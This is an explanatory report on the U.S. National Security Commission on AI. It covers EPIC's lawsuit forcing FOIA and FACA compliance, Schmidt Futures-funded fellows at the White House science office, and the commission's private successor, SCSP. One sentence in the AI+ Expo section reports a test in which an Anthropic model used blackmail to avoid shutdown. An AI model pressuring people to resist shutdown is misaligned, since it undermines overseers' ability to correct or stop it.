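Congress had also allowed for scarce experts in the waiver rules. If the commission needed Schmidt's advice despite his holdings, an authorized official could have put that judgement in writing, and the public could have asked to read it.

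## Was the commission open to the public? The lawsuit over its meetings and records

The commission worked in private for its first year. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020. According to EPIC, it did not announce these meetings in the *Federal Register* or open them to the public. A federal judge later ruled that the commission had to comply with both FOIA and FACA, but by then it had published its interim report.

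### A year of closed meetings

EPIC wrote to the commissioners in February 2019, before their first meeting, and urged them to hold public hearings. According to EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), the commission announced its March and July meetings only a day after holding them, and its May meeting nine days after. When EPIC sued, the commission had not acknowledged a September meeting, which EPIC had learned of from a State Department official's published schedule and a tweet by someone who had briefed the commissioners.

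The commission did ask for outside ideas. In July 2019 Schmidt and Work published a call for papers in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy. In an email that EPIC later obtained, Bajraktari hoped the call would bring in "voices we would be unlikely to hear from otherwise". EPIC pointed out that the magazine describes itself as "For insiders. By insiders." and that contributors had to answer one of five set questions. The commission also offered EPIC a place at a conference that November, but the public could not see the commission's agendas or minutes.

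EPIC had requested records from the Pentagon in February 2019 and from the commission on 11 September. On 27 September it sued both, and also named Schmidt and Bajraktari as defendants in their official roles. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order faster processing of the requests, because EPIC had not shown that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests, and the government maintained that it did not need one.

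### Why FOIA applied

FOIA covers only an "agency", so the court first had to decide whether the commission was one. Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 3 December 2019 that it was. His reasoning had four steps.

1. Since 1974, FOIA's definition of an agency has included any "establishment in the executive branch".
2. Congress placed the commission in the executive branch and classed it as an "independent establishment", which federal law defines as a kind of establishment in the executive branch.
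3. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that almost identical wording made a nuclear safety board an agency under FOIA.
4. The law that created the commission also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and exempted it from FOIA. Congress therefore knew how to write an exemption and had not written one for the AI commission.

The government wanted the judge to look at what the commission did rather than what Congress had called it. Courts apply this test to White House units and exempt from compulsory disclosure those whose only job is to advise the President, because disclosure could interfere with the President's daily work. The government argued that the commission, which had no independent authority and whose members were mostly chosen by lawmakers, raised a similar separation-of-powers problem.

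McFadden replied that the exemption protects people close to the President, and the commission was not in the White House. The government itself had stressed that the President did not control the commission. The judge also saw no constitutional problem with Congress imposing disclosure rules on an independent body. The government's argument was weak because it had no good answer to the statute's wording.

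### Why FACA applied as well

The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument on 1 June 2020.

FACA also covers bodies that Congress creates to advise the President or federal agencies. The AI commission reported to the President as well as Congress, so it met the main test. The government argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees and so fell under the act's exclusion for regular federal staff. McFadden found that they were neither permanent, since they served a temporary body, nor part-time in the legal sense, since they worked at irregular intervals around their day jobs.

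The government had better support for its claim that a body cannot be both an agency and an advisory committee. Several courts had said so since 1973, reasoning that agencies exercise power and advisory committees only give advice. But those decisions concerned an older and narrower definition of "agency", which requires "substantial independent authority". When Congress widened FOIA's definition in 1974, it covered some bodies without that authority, and the commission was one of them.

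EPIC also lost three of its claims because of this distinction. It had brought them under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows people to challenge the conduct of federal agencies in court. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents, and the APA waives that immunity only for agencies under the narrower definition. The commission did not meet that definition because it could not make binding decisions or compel testimony, so McFadden had no power to hear those claims.

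| Law | Test | Did the commission meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA | An establishment in the executive branch | Yes | Had to release existing records on request |
| FACA | A body created or used to advise the President or agencies | Yes | Had to announce and open its meetings and publish its records |
| APA | An authority with substantial independent power | No | EPIC could not sue it under this act |

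Losing the APA claims hurt EPIC very little. Those claims failed because the commission lacked power, which also helped to show that it was an advisory committee. EPIC had also asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes officials carry out a legal duty, and McFadden granted it because no other remedy was available.

The government also warned that the two laws would conflict, because FOIA lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, whereas FACA is meant to open advisers' work to the public. McFadden answered that FACA's section on records is itself subject to FOIA's exemptions. He left any harder conflict to be resolved if it arose. The commission would simply have more duties than a body under one law, since it would have to answer requests for old records and also publish new ones without waiting for a request.

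### What became public

The commission began releasing records in January 2020, after the FOIA ruling, and had made 14 releases to EPIC by the end of February 2021. EPIC (2021) credits the lawsuit with forcing the commission to hold open meetings and disclose records. That seems right, since the government had contested both obligations in court.

The commission held public meetings from the summer of 2020, including the July session at which Horvitz and Clyburn explained their reluctance to propose legal limits on AI. According to the notice for its 1 March 2021 meeting (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021), members had debated draft recommendations and reached consensus in January and February. The March meeting was held to approve the recommendations formally.

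However, the public meetings came late. By June 2020 the commissioners had agreed on their seven principles, published an interim report and sent Congress their first detailed recommendations. They had chosen the direction of their strategy in private before the public could watch them refine it.

Some of the commission's work stayed closed to the public throughout. The commission received classified briefings, which neither law required it to make public. It also withheld Schmidt's financial disclosure form, discussed in the previous section. The four working groups, where members developed proposals by subject, met monthly, about twice as often as the full commission. These meetings could probably stay closed because of FACA's gap for subcommittees.

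FOIA partly made up for this. Because the commission was an agency, EPIC could request its working groups' papers even if FACA did not open their meetings. The public got its first view of those meetings from a release on 30 April 2020, a month before the FACA ruling. A July release included agendas and conclusions. The earlier FOIA ruling therefore did more than the FACA ruling to reveal the commission's detailed work.

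### What the emails and presentations show

The released emails from spring 2019 show that the commission quickly built ties with congressional leaders. In April, Bajraktari reported that an aide to Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, was "an old friend" and had offered to gather 70 to 100 Senate policy staff for a briefing on AI. In May, commission staff met aides to McConnell and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. Bajraktari's summary of Schumer's planned AI bill ended with "We will synchronize our efforts."

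After the Senate briefing on 28 June, Schmidt and Work thanked the two leaders' aides and called them "our most important customer". They offered to preview the commission's findings in October and take comments before the interim report came out. The contact was proper, because Congress had created the commission to advise it and the staff approached leaders of both parties in both chambers. But the offer would have let lawmakers comment on the findings before the public saw them. The emails do not show whether the preview took place.

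The emails also show outsiders contributing in ways that no public notice mentioned:

- Academics at the University of Pennsylvania offered to gather colleagues and write a white paper on research priorities and funding. Bajraktari accepted and asked for it by October.
- An unnamed person whom the commission labelled an "NSCAI Volunteer" was involved in the *War on the Rocks* project.
- When Schmidt was stranded before the May meeting, his support staff offered a conference line. An email signature in the exchange reads "Office of Eric Schmidt, Technical Advisor, Alphabet Inc".

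None of these is improper on its face. Commissions need research help, and the law allowed this one to use volunteers. But the emails do not show who, if anyone, was paying the volunteer, or whether Alphabet paid for the help Schmidt's office gave.

In one presentation, a third party recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and told the commission that "reducing time-to-hire is as important as making good decisions". A separate report on China described the "draconian" consequences of its surveillance but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. EPIC, which opposes such systems, chose these passages for its summaries. They are evidence of what the commission heard or read, but they do not show that its members agreed.

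The records reveal much more about who contacted whom than about what they advised. The commission blacked out the Pennsylvania academics' recommendations, Schmidt's analysis of a paper on computer hardware, and the points he sent from a conference where military AI had come up. It also removed many names. Even a full set of emails would leave out conversations. Schumer's note to Schmidt about his draft bill, for example, refers to "other things we discussed". The released file contains Schmidt's request for a written response to the senator, but not the response.

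EPIC's list of releases has separate email files for only five commissioners: Schmidt and the four executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They were sensible people to ask about, given the concern over company influence, but their files cannot show whether the other ten members had similar contacts. So much of the advice is blacked out that readers also cannot tell from the files whether a company asked for a recommendation and got it.

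### The case for confidentiality

Advisers may speak more candidly in private. A commissioner who thinks the Pentagon is failing at AI, or that a rival's proposal is foolish, may soften the criticism in front of reporters. Allied governments and companies may share less if they expect publication. An early draft can attract lobbying before its writers have decided what they think. In the December ruling, McFadden quoted a 2019 lecture in which Attorney General William Barr said the executive branch's internal deliberative process "cannot function properly if it is public".

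Congress has accepted this argument for some commissions. It exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FOIA and FACA, and that commission was at least as successful as the AI commission in getting its proposals enacted.

These are good reasons to close some discussions, but they do not justify what the AI commission did in its first year. Both laws allow some secrecy, so the commission could have announced each meeting, closed the classified sessions and published an agenda for the rest. It still produced a unanimous report after switching to public meetings, although members may have saved their frankest arguments for the working groups.

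CAIDP complained in February 2021 that the commission had resisted public participation and access to records until EPIC's lawsuit. That is a fair description, but the government's legal position was not frivolous. Earlier court decisions supported the government's claim that no body could be both an agency and an advisory committee, and nobody had tested that claim on a body quite like this one.

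### Subcommittees and the Drone Advisory Committee

Working groups are a general weakness in FACA. The leading recent decision on them is *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had set up the committee to advise it on drones, with a subcommittee and, below that, three task groups. EPIC wanted the subgroups' records and alleged that 18 committee members had ties to the drone industry and that none represented a privacy or consumer group.

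The court ruled against EPIC, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that FACA covers a subgroup only if it advises the government directly, or if the parent committee approves its work with little independent thought. Neither applied here, because the subgroups could not send recommendations to the FAA and minutes showed that the parent committee had asked for changes. The public could see anything the subgroups gave to the parent committee, but not the subgroups' own minutes or the proposals they dropped.

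Katsas also reasoned that senior people usually rely on specialists to study the details, and that a broader rule would force every small task group to have its own charter and a balanced membership. Judge Robert Wilkins dissented, arguing that the FAA had created these groups to get advice for itself, however that advice reached it. He called the result "an easily abusable system", because an agency could let companies develop policy in secret and then pass it through a public committee.

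Wilkins has the stronger argument about FACA's purpose. If members with a financial interest decide which options reach the parent committee, the public never learns what they discarded. Katsas's concern about paperwork is real, but Congress could address it by requiring subgroups to publish their members' names and minutes without imposing all of FACA's other rules on them. EPIC asked the full court to reconsider, warning that the decision gave agencies "a legal roadmap to evade" scrutiny. People For the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, reported that a reconstituted drone committee had meanwhile said it would abandon its subgroups.

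FACA probably would not have covered the AI commission's working groups, even on Wilkins's view. He accepted that the act does not cover subgroups that a committee creates itself, free of government control, and the commissioners had set up their own working groups at their first meeting. The public saw those groups' papers only because the commission was also an agency under FOIA.

### Private groups

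FACA does not cover a private group that no agency set up or uses, and courts read "uses" narrowly. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that rated possible federal judges, although the Justice Department regularly sought its opinion. As Wilkins summarised the later case law, a purely private group comes under the act only if it is "amenable to strict management by agency officials".

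Officials cannot avoid FACA just by calling a group private. LexPlug's *VoteVets Action Fund v. DVA* summarises another 2021 appeals ruling, in a dispute over three men who had organised a meeting with President-elect Trump about reforming the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court held that FACA may cover a private group if the government plausibly formed it and chose its members, even informally.

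Under this test, FACA does not cover the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after the commission closed, unless an agency manages it (see "When the commission became a private project"). A donor can therefore convene 15 experts to write an AI strategy and send it to the government without opening their meetings to the public, although a federal official who convened the same group for the same purpose might have to open them.

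## Officials paid from outside: Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

FACA applies to groups that advise the government, but not to someone who works inside a federal office while an outside organisation pays the salary. The usual legal basis for that arrangement is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, and the dispute over Schmidt's money and the White House science office is largely about how people used the Act.

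Congress originally wanted the act to strengthen state and local governments by letting them exchange staff with federal agencies. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) counted 3,996 agreements in five years and reported that agencies no longer emphasised this purpose. GAO suggested that Congress clarify the programme's purpose, but later recorded that Congress had not acted.

### How an IPA assignment works

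The current rules are in the online regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), and in guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An assignment to a federal agency has four stages.

1. An eligible organisation employs the person. It can be a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research centre or certain kinds of non-profit. The person must have worked there for at least 90 days in a "career position".
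2. If the employer is a non-profit, a federal agency certifies it. The agency checks its founding documents and tax status, and whether one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. Other agencies can then rely on that certification permanently.
3. The person, the employer and the agency sign a written agreement before the work starts. It covers the goals of the assignment, what each side gains, who supervises the person, who pays, and how the conflict-of-interest laws apply.
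4. The person works at the agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency or the employer can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person stops working for the employer.

Until 1997, OPM certified the non-profits and collected the agreements. Agencies now certify the non-profits and keep the agreements themselves, and they do not need OPM's approval for an assignment.

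Most people on these assignments are "on detail", meaning they stay on their employer's payroll. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the side that benefits more should normally pay the larger share, unless it cannot afford to. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined 53 agreements at four agencies and found that the agencies usually reimbursed all or most of the salary, and reimbursed the whole cost in 25 cases. An arrangement in which the outside employer pays everything is therefore legal but not typical, although the science office was short of money and had an obvious reason to want one.

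A person on detail takes orders from the agency, and in the documents that GAO reviewed, every such person had a supervisor there. OPM now allows people on detail to lead projects and assign work to federal staff, but not to rate, reward or discipline those staff. OPM promised GAO that it would state this explicitly, because agencies had been following different rules. NASA let people on assignment manage the performance of federal employees, while the General Services Administration did not let them supervise anyone.

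The main federal ethics laws apply to people on detail as they do to regular staff. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, treats the employer's financial interests as the person's own, so a fellow from a non-profit could not help decide whether that non-profit gets a federal grant. But it does not count the interests of the employer's donors. If a non-profit lends someone to the government to work on AI policy, and one of its donors owns shares in AI companies, section 208 does not by itself require the person on loan to step aside. Ethics officials may still advise stepping aside because of how the arrangement looks.

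### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of the federal criminal code prohibits executive branch employees from taking a salary, or any addition to one, from a non-federal source for their government work. Anyone who makes such a payment faces the same penalties. The ban does not cover special government employees or people who serve without pay, and state and local governments may contribute to salaries.

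Section 209 has no exception for IPA assignments, and the IPA rules in Title 5 of the U.S. Code list it among the laws that apply to people on detail. But those rules give people on detail no right to federal pay, except to make up the difference if their usual salary is below the federal rate for the job. Their ordinary salary therefore has to come from their employer. Congress passed section 209 in 1962 and the IPA in 1970, and the two laws make sense together only if that salary is lawful. Section 209 would still stop anyone else from adding to it.

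The exact path of a donor's money therefore matters. If a donor gives a non-profit general support, and the non-profit uses it to pay an employee it has lent to the government, the non-profit is paying the salary. If the donor agrees to pay for one named person to do one federal job, the donor looks much more like someone who "makes any contribution to" a federal salary. Nobody has shown that Schmidt Futures broke section 209, but the government emails described below explain why lawyers would have worried about it.

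### Why Schmidt Futures needed a non-profit

Companies cannot sponsor IPA assignments. Title 5 limits the "other organizations" that can to non-profits, federally funded research centres, and bodies that represent state or local governments or their officials. That ruled out Schmidt Futures, which the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* traces to Futures Action Network, a limited liability company registered in Delaware.

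In Section 209, Congress made an exception for a separate exchange scheme that lets private-sector employees work at an agency while staying on their company's payroll. The scheme has its own chapter of rules, and a company cannot use the IPA instead.

Schmidt Futures had been interested in the IPA for some time. Its chief innovation officer, Tom Kalil, called the programme "very underappreciated" in a 2019 podcast interview and noted that for-profit companies could not sponsor assignments. In 2020 his colleague Kumar Garg moderated a workshop on how agencies could use the programme more. Both men had worked at the White House science office.

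As a non-profit, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) could employ fellows and lend them to the government, which Schmidt Futures could not do. In 2021 the federation's Day One Project, which Schmidt Futures helped to fund, set up a "talent hub" to place fellows in federal agencies, using the IPA and other hiring powers.

This arrangement fits the wording of the IPA better than its purpose. The rules are designed for someone who already has a job, goes to the government for a while and then returns. OPM wants the agreement to guarantee the old job or a comparable one, and tells agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers. A fellowship like this one instead recruits people in order to place them in government. It could still comply if the federation first employed its fellows in career positions for 90 days, but there is no public record of whether it did.

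### The case of Marc Aidinoff

The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Grassley (2023), a letter from the Republican senator Charles Grassley to the science office's director, Arati Prabhakar, quotes an internal email from August 2021 that Politico had obtained. In the email, Elaine Ho, then the office's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc". She added that he would join as a Day One fellow and that she had already contacted the federation.

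Aidinoff spent six weeks on the fellowship. He then became the office's acting chief of staff, and the fellowship ended.

Schmidt Futures was one of many donors to the programme, but Ho described it as the source of funding for one person. Ho may have worded this loosely. Grassley cites Politico's report that White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. If Ho was being precise, the federation did little more than pass the money on, and the case for treating the salary as Schmidt's contribution is stronger. Grassley also found it unclear why the Department of Energy had sought money to pay someone at the White House.

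Aidinoff's promotion ended his outside funding before he held one of the office's most senior jobs, as an ethics lawyer would want. But he had joined the office on a fellowship that Schmidt's money supported, and within two months he was running the staff.

His short stay also affected what he had to disclose. According to GAO, someone on detail has to file a public financial report only if the post requires one and they expect to serve more than 60 days in the calendar year. He served six weeks, which is less than that, although he may have expected to stay longer. Even a public report would have covered only his own finances, not those of Schmidt or the federation's other donors.

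### Other links to Schmidt

A second staff member received pay indirectly from Schmidt Futures. According to Winters, lawyers at the science office urged another to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Winters also notes that two officials worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. Eric Lander, President Biden's first science adviser and the director of the science office, had previously led the institute.

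Kalil worked at the science office for several months in 2021 as an unpaid consultant while Schmidt Futures still employed him. Section 209 permitted this because the government did not pay him. Section 208 still applied, so he could not take part in any particular matter that would affect Schmidt Futures' finances. He left the post after the office's general counsel, Rachel Wallace, raised ethical objections.

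Wallace, the main internal critic, filed a formal complaint in March 2022. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House Science* quotes her as saying that the legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures" and worried about the influence this gave the organisation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, she also said that the office under Lander had tried to get Schmidt's organisation to pay some staff, and more than a dozen of the office's employees had been associates of Schmidt.

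Schmidt Futures indirectly paid two people, a very small share of the office's staff, although one of them later held a powerful job. The larger group had some connection to Schmidt, which could be money, a past job or a friendship.

Lander resigned in February 2022, before Politico published its report on Schmidt and the science office on 28 March. The stated reason was his treatment of staff. A White House inquiry had found credible evidence that he spoke demeaningly to colleagues, and he apologised. Wallace was among those who had complained about him, so her dispute with the office's leadership was personal as well as legal. That is a reason to check her account against documents, and the August 2021 email supports the central part of it.

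Jason Matheny's move from the commission to the White House differed from the other cases on this list, though it is sometimes grouped with them. He had already held a senior intelligence post before he joined the commission, and nothing suggests that Schmidt paid his salary. In March 2021, the month the commissioners approved the final report, he took a joint role at the science office and the National Security Council as a senior official for technology and national security. He brought the commission's ideas into government, much as Schmidt hoped its former staff would.

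### The fellows at other agencies

The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 Day One fellows across the government. The federation's website listed 22 at the time, and archived pages showed two more whom the federation had since removed. The fellows worked at agencies including the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation, the Federal Trade Commission and the President's budget office.

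That is a small number in a federal workforce of about two million, but a large one for this kind of programme. GAO found that the Department of Energy took in 70 people on IPA assignments over five years, or about 14 a year. The federation reported placing at least six fellows there. If all of them came under the IPA, they would equal more than two-fifths of an average year's intake, though the talent hub also used other hiring powers.

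Two fellows described themselves as Schmidt fellows. One of them, at the Department of Education, also advised Schmidt Futures. Another fellow, at the General Services Administration, was an associate product manager at Schmidt Futures during the fellowship. This person's name disappeared from the federation's list between 23 and 29 March 2022, around the time Politico published its first report. The Tech Transparency Project suspects that the federation was hiding the link. The timing is suggestive, but people also come off such lists when their fellowships end.

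Grassley repeats Politico's statement that Schmidt "helped to fund" the salaries of more than two dozen officials. This is true only in the sense that every donor to the Day One Project helped to pay all its fellows. The amount Schmidt Futures contributed is unknown, and as a company it did not have to report its grants to the tax authorities.

The Tech Transparency Project also argues that many of the fellows worked on subjects in which Schmidt had investments. It notes, for example, that he had money in clean energy start-ups while fellows worked at the Department of Energy. This is weak evidence, because Schmidt invested in so many kinds of technology that almost any technical post in the government would overlap with something he owned.

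The group's example from the immigration service, where a fellow worked on AI and immigration, is weaker still. It infers from an interview that Rebellion Defense, the AI contractor in which Schmidt had invested, had contracts with the service. In the interview, one of the company's engineers recalled meeting some of its founders while working with the service. That does not show that the company had a contract, let alone that the fellow had anything to do with one.

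A project on Pentagon budgeting offers better evidence of Schmidt Futures' influence. According to the federation's 2021 annual report, Schmidt Futures funded an effort to rethink how the Defense Department prepares its budget. The work included listing candidates to serve on, and to staff, a federal commission on the subject. Officials could ignore the names, but a donor was paying an outside group to suggest who should advise the government.

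### How the White House and Schmidt Futures replied

According to Becker's Hospital Review, the White House told Politico that its ties to Schmidt were not unusual and that it had dealt with all the ethical issues. Some evidence supports the claim about ethics. Lawyers intervened over one fellowship, Kalil left, and Aidinoff's outside funding stopped when he became acting chief of staff. But Wallace, one of the lawyers who raised these concerns, did not think the office had resolved them.

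The claim that nothing was unusual is only partly right. Federal agencies have borrowed staff from outside for decades, and the science office did so under President Trump. But of the 22 assignments that GAO described at the Army and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, only three were filled by people from non-profits. The rest were filled by people from universities and federally funded research centres, which have plenty of work for their employees to return to.

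Schmidt Futures replied that it had supported the science office's staff through the federation's talent hub and was "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" behind the Day One Project. The Tech Transparency Project countered that an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* credited Schmidt Futures with having "led" the effort to create the project, and that the federation's annual report listed it first among its funders. Kalil and Garg both spoke at the launch. Schmidt Futures was clearly more than an ordinary donor. But judging its reply requires knowing what share of the money it gave, which neither its place on the list nor the number of other donors shows.

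The federation argued that the programme used existing hiring powers to put people into "places of critical need across government". GAO had found that agencies valued IPA assignments for much the same reason, and because they were quicker than ordinary hiring. This is a good argument for outside assignments, but a less persuasive one for letting a donor with large technology investments pay for them, since an agency could reimburse the salary instead.

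### Did the science office's policies follow Schmidt's views?

If Schmidt's money had bought control over the science office's AI policy, the office would probably have pushed for his priorities. He wanted a technology council in the White House and much more federal spending on AI research. His new organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, warned in its first newsletter against "national regulation FOMO", the fear of missing out on regulating AI.

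The office's best-known work on AI from this period, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, was about protecting people from AI rather than investing in it. Its five principles called for systems to be safe, avoid discrimination and respect privacy, and for people to know when a system is affecting them and be able to turn to a human instead. It opposed continuous surveillance at work, in schools and in housing where this would limit people's rights or opportunities. The Blueprint's position on notice and explanation was closer to what EPIC had asked the commission for than to what the commission recommended.

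The office is unlikely to have adopted this position to repair its reputation after the reports about Schmidt, because Lander and his deputy Alondra Nelson publicly called for an AI bill of rights in October 2021, well before the press coverage. Their call came some two months after Ho's email about Aidinoff's funding. Lander was also the official with the closest ties to Schmidt.

A more serious objection is that the Blueprint had no legal force. It did not restrict any lawful activity by a government agency, including national security work. A company that feared regulation might have been content with principles that nobody had to follow. Six months before the Blueprint came out, Winters argued that federal policy favoured developing AI over protecting people's rights, and noted that agencies had still not carried out an executive order to publish how they used AI. That criticism is fair,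 but the same problem existed under President Trump, before any of these fellows arrived, so it is poor evidence that they caused it.

The spending figures do not show much deference to Schmidt either. For fiscal 2022 the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research, according to Winters, while the commission had recommended $2 billion. But the administration prepared that request in the first months of 2021, before Aidinoff's fellowship, so it is evidence of the commission's standing in the White House and not of the effect, if any, of the outside salaries. Biden never created the technology council, and although the science office helped lead the task force on the National AI Research Resource, Congress had ordered that work before he took office.

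Any influence may also have been in a field other than AI, such as biotechnology. Schmidt chaired the board of a biomedical institute, and both Schmidt Futures and the Day One Project wanted the Department of Commerce to have a leading role in the "bioeconomy", meaning industry based on biotechnology. In September 2022 Biden signed an executive order to promote biotechnology, but he put his national security adviser, not Commerce, in charge of coordinating it, in consultation with the science office and his economic adviser.

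On this evidence, Schmidt is unlikely to have controlled the office's AI policy. Smaller effects are harder to rule out. A fellow might have changed a paragraph in a draft, arranged a meeting or recommended a friend for a job, and the finished policies would look much the same. Checking for such effects would require knowing what each fellow worked on.

### Grassley's requests and the gaps in federal records

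Grassley asked for this information on 10 January 2023 and gave the office two weeks to provide it. He wanted a list of everyone who had worked there on an IPA assignment under Biden, with their duties, and a separate list of those the federation had paid in whole or part. He also asked for the written agreements for these assignments, records that mentioned Schmidt or his organisations, the office's correspondence with them, and an explanation of how the office checked IPA candidates for conflicts of interest.

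His letter relied heavily on Politico's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the facts. Its most useful request was for the agreements, which could show whether the fellows worked on anything that affected Schmidt's investments, and whether the federation actually employed them or only passed along the money.

The office may have answered Grassley privately, but the government's central records would not have given the public the same information. GAO reported in January 2022, two months before the Schmidt story broke, that OPM did not know how many people were on IPA assignments. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 people had joined it this way between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database showed one. Agencies did not have to report people on detail, and the four agencies GAO examined, which did not include the science office, used only details.

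GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM refused, arguing that this would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme, and that agencies already kept good records of their own. GAO replied that most of the agencies had produced the figures promptly when asked. Copies of the agreements may not survive, because the eCFR text requires each agency to keep one but lets the agency decide for how long.

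## When the commission became a private project

The commission closed on 1 October 2021, and four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). It kept much of the commission's staff and its main message, that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI. But SCSP belongs to the Schmidts' foundation, so most of the openness and ethics rules that applied to the commission do not apply to it.

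### What carried over

According to SCSP, Schmidt is its founder and chair. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive, and Robert Work, its vice chair, joined the board of advisers. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 13 other former commission staff at SCSP in 2022. By then Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, was SCSP's chief operating officer. Angela Ponmakha, the commission's designated federal officer, became SCSP's chief of staff. FACA requires such an officer to attend an advisory committee's meetings, but this requirement does not apply to SCSP.

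By December 2024 the advisers also included Mac Thornberry, who had appointed Schmidt to the commission while he was in Congress.

SCSP has a wider agenda than the commission had. It began with six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms. SCSP's *What We Do* states that its mission is to make recommendations to strengthen American competitiveness as AI and other new technologies change the country. It calls 2025 to 2030 "the critical window". The commission had set 2025 as its deadline for getting the Pentagon ready for AI.

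SCSP's stated model is the Special Studies Project, a private effort to define national goals that Nelson Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger launched in 1956. Kissinger, who wrote a book about AI with Schmidt, spoke at SCSP's second board meeting in February 2022. Wealthy Americans were sponsoring national strategy long before Schmidt did, but Rockefeller's project, unlike SCSP, did not grow out of a federal commission.

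### A project inside the Schmidts' foundation

SCSP's website described it in 2022 as a private foundation, but the Tech Transparency Project could not find a separate registration for it with the tax authorities or in Virginia, where it has its offices. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022), a tax return for 2021, lists SCSP among the foundation's own activities, next to an award programme for teenagers, and Bajraktari among its officers. Schmidt is the foundation's president. SCSP was therefore part of his foundation from the start, which explains the lack of a separate registration and tied it more closely to him than a think tank is tied to even its largest donor.

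The arrangement may have changed since. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a listing from May 2026, names the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation as SCSP's parent, though it says the money still comes through the original fund. Tax data in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* are consistent with a partial move, since the fund stopped paying Bajraktari in May 2023 but still paid Gable $418,971 in 2024.

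SCSP cost the foundation $2.05 million in 2021, when it existed for only three months. Granted AI, a website that compiles data on foundations, lists SCSP's expenses in a later year as $13.4 million. That year is probably 2022, because the salaries listed match that year's return. If so, SCSP spent more in its first full year than the $10 million Congress gave the commission in total, although the commission also had free help from federal agencies. The foundation had $1.59 billion in assets at the end of 2024, so it could afford to run SCSP for decades.

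SCSP had about 30 full-time staff at the end of 2023, and it pays its senior people well. Bajraktari earned $579,500 in 2022, more than three times the $176,300 ceiling on most civil service salaries that year. Gable earned $407,000 and Ponmakha $362,700. These salaries help SCSP keep people whom technology companies would also like to hire. They also give Schmidt more power over the staff than he had at the commission, where he was one of 15 members and did not pay the staff.

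### Reports, summits and the AI Expo

SCSP published its first large report, on the country's competitiveness in the middle of the decade, in September 2022. In 2023 it ran war games with the research organisation RAND about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and published a report on generative AI. It also makes grants, including one to an Australian institute that tracks which countries lead in important technologies.

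Winters, the EPIC lawyer, objected in 2022 to an SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI regulation partly to "virtue signaling". SCSP's later work suggests it was not simply opposed to regulation. In June 2023 it published a memo on which authorities could govern AI, and that November a framework, written with a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, for identifying the uses of AI with the most serious consequences.

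Senior officials attend SCSP's events. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, spoke at its 2022 summit. In April 2025 SCSP, the private successor to the NSCAI, held a conference on AI and biotechnology with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created and which was still advising it.

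The largest gathering is the AI+ Expo in Washington, which Goldman (2025) described in a Fortune article, *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*. At the June 2025 event, military leaders discussed Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian air bases, procurement experts talked about speeding up Pentagon purchases, and OpenAI promoted a model it had installed on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Goldman thought the Expo "served up" Schmidt's view of AI, business and defence as parts of one contest. She heard nothing there, or at a separate industry gala that week, about AI and copyright, or about a recent test in which an Anthropic model used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

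One reporter cannot hear every session, and people don't expect a trade show to be balanced. But the Expo lets companies that want government contracts meet the officials who influence purchasing, and it carries the name of a body that also advises the government on what to buy. The commission met with companies too, but it did not run an exhibition for them.

### Which duties ended

| Duty | The commission | SCSP |
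|---|---|---|
| Open meetings | Had to announce its meetings and open them unless an exemption applied | Decides for itself whom to invite |
| Records requests | Had to answer requests under FOIA | Has no such duty; FOIA covers only what federal agencies hold about it |
| Membership | Lawmakers and two Cabinet secretaries chose the members, and FACA required a balance of views | Chooses its own board, advisers and staff |
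| Ethics forms | Members reported their finances to the government | Files no federal ethics forms, though the foundation's tax returns show the pay of officers and top staff |
| End date | Congress set one and extended it once | Has none |

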